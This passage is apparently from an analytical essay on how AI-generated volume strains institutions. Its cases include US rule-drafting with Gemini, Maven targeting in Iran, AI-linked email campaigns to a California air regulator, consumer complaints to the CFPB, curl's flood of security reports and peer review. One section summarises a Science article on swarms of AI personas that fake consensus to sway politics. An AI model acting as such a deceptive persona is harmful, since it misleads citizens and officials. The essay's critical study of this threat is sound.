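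The news organisation ProPublica revealed the plan after reading internal records and interviewing six of the department's employees. In December 2025 more than 100 employees watched a demonstration of Google's AI model Gemini. One of them recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation, which people would have to obey.

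At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days for taking a rule from idea to a full draft ready for White House review. Gemini was to produce the first version in no more than 20 minutes. Zerzan said, "We're flooding the zone," and the meeting notes record him as saying that a rule did not have to be perfect, or even very good, as long as it was "good enough".

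The effort of writing used to limit how many rules an agency could issue, just as it limited how many stories people sent to Clarkesworld. A team of experts that spent six months on each rule would finish two a year. At 30 days each, it would finish twelve, with a sixth as much time for each. That might be enough if Gemini did the routine work well and the experts spent their time on the rest. But the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

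The presenter did not seem very worried that Gemini might make things up, because staff would check its drafts. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread a machine's writing. Another called the plan "wildly irresponsible", since a mistake in these rules can lead to lawsuits or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the regulations.

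Neither the department nor Zerzan answered ProPublica's questions, so the case for the plan comes from what officials said inside the department, mainly that the present process is too slow. That argument is stronger than the critics allow, because people can also die waiting for a good safety rule. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks it makes sense to try such tools, with a lot of scepticism. Other researchers told ProPublica that AI could be useful as a closely supervised research assistant.

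The legal risk grows as staff hand over more of the reasoning. Federal rules must rest on reasoned decisions. An agency usually gives its reasons in the introduction to the rule, which the presenter dismissed as mostly "word salad", and courts look there when someone challenges the rule. If Gemini writes a fluent justification after officials have chosen the outcome, a judge may ask whether anyone at the department actually reasoned that way. Blaming Gemini would not help the department much if other judges followed McMahon.

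A wish for speed explains Zerzan's position better than misplaced trust in AI, since he apparently expected mediocre drafts and decided that they would do. The presenter comes closer to over-reliance, because he was confident that proofreading would catch the errors. There is less evidence than in the grants case that AI served as cover, because nobody has shown that the department used Gemini to justify a rule it had already settled on. It could easily do so, however. A DOGE presentation leaked in July 2025 proposed using AI to help abolish half of all federal regulations, a target set before any AI had analysed the rules.

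It is unclear how far the plan has gone. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January 2026. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

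### Maven and the school in Minab

Officials made much graver decisions in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the public knows far less about how they made them. Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to sift intelligence and help officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

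A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that people had stopped checking them, because the time available for each target depends on how many people were checking. If each target needed an hour of an analyst's time, 42 analysts on duty at all times could have covered them all.

There are conflicting accounts of the cause. American officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly also used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

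These explanations can overlap. If an old record still listed the school as a military building, a human planner without any AI might have made the same mistake. AI would be partly the cause if it put the building on a list and an officer approved it, skipping a check he would otherwise have made. The officials' account suggests that trust was misplaced and that speed made the problem worse. It gives no reason to think that anyone used Maven as cover for a strike on a school. But the account rests on press reports, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven suggested the target, who approved it, or what that person had been told about the building.

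## AI-written messages to regulators: a clean-air vote and consumer complaints

The Department of Transportation wants to use AI to help write its proposed rules, and the public can use AI to write comments on them. In June 2025, the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area voted down two rules after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them through a company that advertises its AI. California has since passed a law partly in response, although nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the emails.

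### The rules and the campaign against them

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in the smoggiest part of the United States. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and the district's staff spent nearly two years on rules to reduce these emissions. Under the plan, as Takemura describes it in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had to raise electric models to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district expected the rules to eventually cut emissions by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

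Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised the emails. He hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later described their work in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*. CiviClick guaranteed its results. It contacted more than half a million people from its database and produced over 20,000 messages to the district.

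Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick therefore ran a second round, which brought in three times as many emails as the first. If the 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 emails came in the first and 15,000 in the second, and anyone who wrote both times counts twice. The total is 4% of the people contacted, which is a believable response from people who have supported campaigns before, so the number of emails doesn't prove that anyone forged them.

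The Los Angeles Times revealed the campaign in February 2026, in a story that also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink told the newspaper that the district had explained the cost of the rules poorly and that CiviClick had helped educate people. He seems not to understand the rules well himself, since he said in the sponsored article that one of them was about air conditioners.

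He did not say who had paid for the campaign or how much. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules. This is a good reason to ask whether the company paid for the emails, but not evidence that it did. Clevinger mentioned a client but did not name it, and praised Klink for raising the money.

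### Who wrote the emails?

Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names, though this could also happen if the platform sent emails on its users' behalf.

The district's staff wrote to 172 of the people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

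Five replies are far too few to establish that 60% of the emails, or 12,000, were fakes. People who discover an email sent in their name without their knowledge may also be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one. Suppose staff picked the 172 names at random. If all 167 people who did not reply had written their emails, fewer than 2% of the 20,000 emails were forged, or about 350. If none of them had, the figure is about 99%. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

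The evidence of forgery is better for a similar campaign near San Francisco. A group organised by the Bay Area Council used a platform called Speak4, which also advertises its AI, to send emails to the board of the local air regulator. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had never agreed to the emails sent in their names, according to a Sierra Club press release reprinted as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said of his letter, "This was forged." In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

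None of this establishes that AI wrote the messages. Clevinger has denied that CiviClick used AI in the Southern California campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. Clevinger had earlier boasted that the campaign used "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters, which could describe either AI-written messages or a template with a few blanks filled in.

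CiviClick has a commercial reason to make its emails look different from one another. Its *Winning at the Statehouse*, a piece aimed at trade associations, warns that legislators' staff recognise form letters within seconds and count them all as one item, and claims that a hundred personal emails regularly achieve what a thousand identical ones can't. Until recently, a campaign that wanted personal letters needed people willing to write them. AI can now vary the wording of 20,000 letters for very little money, so officials can no longer tell from the wording how much effort the senders made.

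In March 2026, 22 state and local politicians asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. Takemura reported in mid-March that nobody had opened a formal investigation. An investigator could demand CiviClick's records, which should show who agreed to send an email, what software wrote it and who paid.

### Did the emails change the vote?

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five on 6 June 2025. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, because an item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than half a dozen comments. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote. Both men were advertising their services at the time. Clevinger also slightly understated the margin, because two members would have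 had to switch sides for the rules to pass, and one switch would have produced a tie.

The board also faced pressure from other sources. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in the region, had warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost.

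Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, one of the board members who voted no, explained his vote three days later in a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). He said the rules would have put a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. This doesn't show whether the emails influenced him, because cost was also the theme of Klink's campaign. He could have reached the same view from the emails, from the mayors, or from his own estimate of heat pump prices.

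The emails probably made it easier to vote no, but nobody can show that the rules would have passed without them. The board sent the proposals back to a committee, and by March 2026 it had set no date to reconsider them. If the staff's estimate that the rules would prevent 2,500 deaths between 2027 and 2053 is right, each year of delay means more than 90 additional deaths on average.

### Why regulators count, and why federal law doesn't ask them to

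The board's members include county supervisors and city councillors, who have to win elections. They have good reason to notice 20,000 emails, since the effort of writing used to show that the sender was serious. Christopher Cabaldon, a state senator and former mayor, points out in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that if AI reduces that effort to nothing, politicians can't tell what matters to people.

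By contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make regulations, does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. It directs them to consider the arguments, as Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*. Both men have read and answered public comments as federal officials.

Suppose an agency proposes a new brake for freight trains. Ten thousand people write that it is too expensive, and one engineer writes that it fails below minus 20 degrees. The agency has two objections to answer, and the engineer's may well be more important. It makes sense to judge objections by their content rather than by how many people raise them, because a regulation is supposed to rest on reasons and the people who write in are not a fair sample of the public.

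The federal approach works well against 10,000 identical letters. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, publishes one letter to represent a whole mass mailing. The approach works less well if AI has reworded every letter, because someone has to check whether any of them contains a new argument. At two minutes each, 10,000 letters would take one official more than eight weeks of full-time reading. AI can help sort them, but the agency then has to trust it not to discard a letter that makes a new argument.

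Politicians and journalists count comments regardless of what the law says, and people were exploiting this before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Marcum and Paine attribute them largely to a bot scheme. Published comments on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, rose from an average of 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015, well before ChatGPT, and to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. Much of the total comes from a few proposals that attract huge organised campaigns.

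Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment counts on Regulations.gov without writing anything. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, and the form added any number up to 999,999 to the official count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe trying this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal. Its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

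Marcum and Haddad reported the problem in July, and on 4 September the agency that runs the website removed the question from the form. The old numbers are still there. Reporters had written that 500,000 people commented on a White House proposal about research grants, but only about 165,000 comments have appeared. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody typed in a false number, but they can't think of another explanation.

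This is a stronger example of a broken count than the California emails. It involved no AI, so better detection of AI text would not have helped.

### Personas that could answer back

In January 2026 the journal Science published a more general warning about faked public opinion, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues. They describe groups of AI personas that work towards a common political goal, each with a stable identity and a memory of past conversations. Such personas could join online communities, adapt to replies and make a fringe view look like the consensus.

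The article offers a forecast and proposals, and reports no new experiment. Language models can hold a long conversation in character and persuade people in tests, but there is much less evidence that anyone has combined these abilities into a swarm that changed a vote or a law. The article gives good reason to prepare for such swarms, though it is a poor basis for estimating how much of today's public debate is fake.

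The California case helps show why the idea is worrying. The district discovered three suspicious emails because they carried the names of real people, who could say they had not written them. A persona with its own email account would have confirmed that it sent the message. The district is considering a secure portal that checks whether each commenter is human, which would make personas much harder to use than they are with email.

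### What California banned

Cabaldon introduced a bill on the subject in February 2026. No legislator voted against it in the final votes, and the governor signed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) contains the text, which does three main things:

- For the purposes of several laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making, an AI system does not count as a "person" or a member of the public.
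- Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being contacted a government agency.
- People may still use AI for their own dealings with the government, as long as they don't do so much more often than an ordinary person would.

The Legislature heard an exaggerated version of the evidence. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, quotes city and county associations that supported it. They wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the 20,000 emails, and that many people had told the district they knew nothing about them. Only three people had told the district this, and CiviClick denies that AI generated the emails.

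The law would also be hard to use against a campaign like Klink's. If CiviClick did not use AI, as Clevinger says, the ban on impersonation with AI would not apply even if every email was forged, and prosecutors would have to rely on other laws. If CiviClick did use AI but the residents agreed to the letters, nobody was impersonated. An older California law against undisclosed bots would not cover the campaign either, because it applies only to sales and elections.

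Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They asked how an official could tell that a comment came from AI without questioning its sender. People may comment under an alias at local meetings in California, and a town clerk could use the law as an excuse to ignore someone troublesome. The committee accepted part of this criticism and added the protection for people who use AI themselves, which matters especially to people with disabilities.

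But the limit on volume could also hinder legitimate requests. A journalist who wants to know how 400 California cities use a certain type of police camera has to send 400 records requests. That is more than ordinary participation, and a city that doesn't want to answer might object that she used AI to write them. The committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill's effect was not entirely clear, since no agency was treating AI as a person.

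### Complaints that worked better with AI

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. It forwards each complaint to the company, which should normally answer within 15 days. Unlike a vote, a complaint concerns one person's account, and the company can check it against its records.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2025), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, examined 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They ran each one through Winston AI, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text, and counted a complaint as AI-written only if that estimate was at least 99%. Almost no complaints met this threshold before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which suggests that false alarms were rare. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met it. A second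 detector gave the same result as the first in 94.1% of cases.

Companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the AI-written complaints, compared with 39.9% of those almost certainly written by humans. The difference remained when Shin and colleagues compared complaints about the same kind of problem and allowed for changes over time.

However, people who use ChatGPT may also be richer or more persistent, and might have done better anyway. Shin and colleagues tried to account for this by using data from before ChatGPT's release on internet access and command of English in each complainant's neighbourhood. Both affect whether somebody uses AI. If they don't affect the company's answer in any other way, any link between them and relief must come from AI use. That is a strong assumption, because poor English could itself weaken a complaint. Shin and colleagues offer tests in support of it,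 but acknowledge that the method can't rule out every hidden difference. They also ran controlled experiments, in which polishing a complaint with a language model made a favourable response more likely. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that AI helps.

AI writing help seems to have first reached some of the people who needed it most. A bank customer who could describe a wrongful charge in Vietnamese, but not in good English, could now write the sort of English that a complaints department takes seriously. Shin and colleagues divided neighbourhoods into five groups by the share of residents with limited English, which ranged from about 4% to about 60%. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, AI-written complaints spread fastest in the neighbourhoods where that share was highest. By 2024 the differences had largely gone.

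However, relief means only that the company gave the customer something, not that the customer was right. It is usually a correction, such as the removal of an entry from a credit report, rather than money. A well-written letter may also help someone escape a debt they really owe.

### A flood that was already rising

The bureau now receives far more complaints than it did when ChatGPT appeared. These are the totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026):

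| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

AI can't have started the rise in complaints, because they nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It also can't explain most of the volume in early 2024, when nine in ten complaints did not look clearly AI-written. It may have contributed more since then, but Shin and colleagues' data stop in March 2024, early in the two years in which complaints doubled twice.

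Credit reports are the subject of 88% of the complaints. A lender can refuse someone a mortgage because of an error in a credit report or an accurate record of an unpaid bill, so people have a motive to dispute both. According to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bureau blames credit repair companies that use complaints as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and new AI services that dispute accurate information to raise people's credit scores. A credit repair company doesn't need AI to file these complaints, since it can copy one letter for thousands of clients.

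The totals overstate the evidence of abuse. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, 8% of those they received, because they suspected the customer of fraud. One credit reporting company, judging complaints about itself, made more than nine-tenths of these returns. Either it receives far more fraudulent complaints than other companies do, or it suspects fraud much more readily.

In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced restrictions on filing complaints. People who open an account on its website must verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The website tells them to dispute an error with the credit reporting company before they complain to the bureau, and the bureau is considering whether to let companies send back complaints from people who haven't done so. Anyone who files for somebody else must disclose it. The bureau developed the changes with Equifax,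 Experian and TransUnion, the three companies that run the national credit reporting system and stand to gain most from fewer complaints.

A check on phone numbers will probably stop some bulk filing. It will also stop a few people who share a phone or have just lost their number, who are more likely to be poor. Telling people to go to the company first may change less than the bureau hopes, because customers said they had already tried in 88% of the credit reporting complaints, though companies' own figures differ. A person with weak English who used ChatGPT to write a truthful complaint has to pass the same checks as a company that files thousands, even though she did nothing to cause the problem.

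AI helps in her case because she supplies facts the bank can check, and the bank doesn't have to guess from her prose how strongly she feels. An email to the air district contains almost no facts. It is useful to a board member mainly as a sign that one more resident cares, so having AI write it removes most of its value. The harm is greater if a company paid for the email and the resident never saw it.

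Of the new restrictions, the duty to disclose a third party comes closest to addressing that problem, because it concerns who is behind a message rather than what software wrote it. SB 1159 includes no such duty. If a consultant repeated Klink's campaign next year, with real residents and carefully varied letters, the law would not require him to tell the board who his client was.

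## The software project curl: from false security reports to too many true ones

Software maintainers can check a reported security flaw against their code, but this may take hours of skilled work. In 2025, people used AI to send the maintainers of curl, one of the most widely used programs in the world, a stream of reports about flaws that did not exist. In 2026, most of the reports described real problems, and the maintainers had more work than ever.

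curl moves data across the internet. A programmer can download a file with it by typing a command, and other software can build it in, so that a car can fetch an update or a television can load a film. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at up to 30 billion, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The program is open source, which means that anyone may read the code, use it and propose changes, and no company owns the project.

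Seven people handle curl's security reports. Stenberg works on the project full time, but in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report security flaws privately so that the maintainers could fix them before criminals found them. Reporters used HackerOne, a website that hosts such schemes, and could earn from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg reported that by the time the bounty ended, it had paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

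### A crash that never happened

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx (2025) submitted the report *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, sends several streams of data through one connection. evilginx claimed that a hostile server could send curl data that made stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 depend on stream 3. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it, and might let the attacker run their own code on the victim's machine.

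evilginx supplied evidence that looked thorough: code to turn a real test server into a hostile one, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows where a program failed. According to this output, curl had crashed in a function called "ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame", and one of the processor's registers contained the letter A eight times. Since the hostile server sent long runs of As, this suggested that the server's data had ended up where curl kept its own.

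A reviewer who searches for the function will find that it does not exist. But a reporter with a real crash might have copied a name wrongly, so a careful reviewer also has to set up the server and run curl against it, only to find that curl does not crash. evilginx's debugger session and the row of As were also fictitious. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg admitted in a conference talk in early 2026 that he had wasted far too much time on this report, partly because he had little experience of such reports then.

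Three or four members of the team look at each report, and each spends between half an hour and three hours on it, so one report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. A volunteer with three hours a week can spend all of them checking a report of a crash that never happened.

### What it costs to find one real flaw

Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. At 15%, reviewers read about 7 reports for each real vulnerability, and at 5% they read 20. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the time they need to find one real vulnerability rises from about 20 hours to 60.

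In one week of December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve reports through HackerOne and no confirmed vulnerabilities, although some good reports arrived by other routes. On the same assumption, handling the twelve would have taken 36 hours.

Only about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but he also thought researchers might simply have found the easy flaws already. This second explanation looks weaker now, since reporters found far more flaws in 2026.

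Reports are so much cheaper to produce than to check that even a good scanner can cause trouble. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer spending half an hour on each would need 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

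### February to June 2026

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Only eight came in during the following month, and one of them was real, according to *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. But GitHub sent the full text of each report by email, which could leak a secret flaw, and the team could not publish the false reports or label them as slop. The project therefore returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*), and new reports arrived immediately.

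The reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of confirmed reports was back at 15 or 16% and slop was no longer a problem. Nearly all reporters were using AI, and they were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend.

In May the team was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them, and for the first time his wife expressed concern about his hours. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, attributes the increase to a blog post of 11 May in which Stenberg announced that Anthropic's model Mythos had found a single vulnerability in curl. Researchers apparently took this as a challenge. But the post can only have added to the increase, because the number of reports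 had already doubled.

The table gives a rough idea of the workload. The hours per report are assumptions, and the other figures are rounded from Stenberg's.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of review per report (assumed) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hours of review per real vulnerability | 20 | 60 | 40 |
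| Hours of review a week | 4.5 | 10.5 | 42 |

On these assumptions, finding a real vulnerability took a third less work in spring 2026 than in 2025, but the team had four times as much reviewing to do. It also had to write a fix for each confirmed flaw, work out when it had entered the code, and publish a detailed warning.

In early June Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, said he had apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The release later that month fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities.

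### A month off, and then ten reports a day

The project accepted no security reports in July. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that anyone with an emergency could wait until August or buy a support contract, since paying customers would still get full service. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers rested and caught up on neglected parts of the code, that no emergency came to light, and that several other projects also took time off.

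No company bought a contract because of the pause, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also be used to getting curl's security work for free.

On 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to report the first high-severity flaw in curl in almost three years. If Tong had found it in early July, the report could have waited a month. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

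Reports then increased to about ten a day over one weekend in October and the days after it, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project responded by making flaws of low or medium severity public from 26 October, and now keeps only the serious ones secret until it has repaired them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, did not expect each report to take less work, but he hoped that outsiders would do some of it. He accepted that criminals would also see the minor flaws earlier, because these flaws are not terrible and the key maintainers were close to their limit.

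### Forty-five vulnerabilities, of which five held up

At the end of October a curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source programs for security flaws. On 5 November the project received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
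- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 11% identified actual vulnerabilities and 91% identified something to repair. The team had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability and might have accepted a few more a year earlier. As of 18 November, eleven of the problems were still unrepaired, and nobody had looked at 23 further bugs that Anthropic had listed separately.

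### Why accurate reports are harder to deal with

People often tell Stenberg to ignore the "AI slop". He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the word no longer fits, because the reports are typically correct, and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. Closing a false report, such as evilginx's, did not carry that risk.

The curl project can't drop even the least serious of the true reports. Vulnerabilities receive numbers in CVE, an international catalogue that companies use to decide what to update. If curl refused to number a genuine flaw, the finder could appeal and somebody else would number it.

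The curl case is strong evidence that volume alone can overload an institution, and weaker evidence that poor output corrupts one. The overload grew when false reports largely disappeared. The false reports of 2025 took up the team's time and hurt its morale, but reviewers kept rejecting them, much as Neil Clarke kept rejecting machine-written stories at Clarkesworld.

But the quality of the AI still matters. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's security reports described ordinary bugs, which are less urgent than vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's scanner had rated severity correctly, the team would have had five security problems to assess in November and could have put the 36 bugs in the normal queue. Some of the scanner's proposed repairs were almost exactly right, but the maintainers had to write most of the repairs themselves. An AI that rated and repaired flaws as well as it finds them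 would save the maintainers a good part of this work.

Unlike short stories or lawsuits, the supply of flaws may run out. The typical vulnerability reported in curl is more than six years old. Stenberg expects this age to fall once researchers have found most of the old mistakes, and he is convinced that the flood of reports will end, though he can't tell whether that will take six months or four years (*[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*). He is less hopeful about the strange combinations of settings that AI keeps trying, because they are almost infinite in number and hardly anyone would use them.

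### What users gained

As a result, curl is safer for everyone who uses it. One of the flaws repaired in June had been there since March 2001. AI found all of these flaws, and a criminal with the same tools could have found them too.

The high-severity flaw in September was the most valuable find. When curl uploaded data to a hostile server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and so run the attacker's code. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely, because the upload had to be about the right size and the attacker needed to know a lot about the victim's system. A crash was more likely. Even an unlikely attack is worth preventing in software with billions of installations.

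Most of the other findings matter much less. Users usually report a bug because it has affected them, whereas AI tends to find problems that nobody has run into. Nobody can say how many attacks the fixes have prevented, and the fixes protect only people who install the new version.

Seven maintainers check the reports, but the benefits go to others. Billions of users get better security for free, and AI companies can advertise their results. AISLE, for instance, boasts of finding more than twice as many of the June vulnerabilities as its nearest rival.

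### Which defences worked

The project's first defence, from May 2025, was to require everyone who reported a flaw to say whether they had used AI. Willison quotes Stenberg's warning that anyone who said yes would get further questions to test their intelligence, which gave people a good reason to lie. Three or four reporters admitted using AI, and after that hardly anyone did. The question would be of little use now, because AI has helped with every recent report, including the good ones.

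Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers the reputation score of people who submit bad reports, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose. According to a message on curl's mailing list, the team wanted to require a minimum score, but HackerOne did not allow it. Public shaming worked a little better. By November 2025 Stenberg had published a list of 36 reports, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, but many reporters use pseudonyms, and some believed they were helping.

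It is harder to say whether ending the payments worked. Reports fell sharply in February, but the project changed websites at the same time, and reports came back as soon as HackerOne reopened. The slop disappeared, perhaps because people hoping for easy money had left. Better AI models could also explain this, and they would explain why other projects saw the same improvement and why the total number of reports rose without any reward. Money was never the whole cause, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in their reports. The team considered charging a fee to submit a report but decided it would be a lot of trouble and would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

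In October the project limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they use AI. Some scientific conferences have set similar limits on papers. The rule is too new to judge, but it can be applied without guessing whether a person or AI wrote a proposal. Such a limit would help less with security reports, because most come from first-time reporters.

The project also uses AI to review its own code. By February 2026 these tools had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, and each one the team fixes leaves one fewer for outsiders to report. The maintainers still have to judge the reports that arrive, and curl's current policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words. This restores a little of the effort that writing a report used to require, and a person who can't do it probably hasn't understood the flaw.

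## Scientific papers and peer review under a flood of AI writing

A curl maintainer who doubts a report can run the program and see whether it crashes. Scientists rarely have such a test for a new paper, so they rely on peer review. An editor sends the paper to a few specialists, who check the methods and the argument and write reviews recommending whether to accept it, and the editor then decides. According to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, reviewers judge whether the claims are correct, which can take a huge amount of work to verify, and whether they matter, which is a question of taste.

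Almost nobody gets paid for peer review. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of it as a service to their field. This works as long as the people who submit papers can also review them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. A field that recruits reviewers this fast probably has to accept many with little experience.

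### More papers, and prose that no longer shows quality

The best study of how AI writing affects research output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the websites arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

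To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They flagged a newer abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was similar enough to that of the rewrites. The method misses people who edit AI text heavily. Authors counted as "adopters" from the month of their first flagged abstract. After that, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

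Those figures are probably too high. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent rise even when output hasn't changed. Suppose Ana posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 30% of all papers at random. The month before her first flag contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be a month in which she posted little. Under a standard model of random arrivals, she averages 0.7 papers in that month. If researchers use it as the baseline, her normal output afterwards looks 43% higher.

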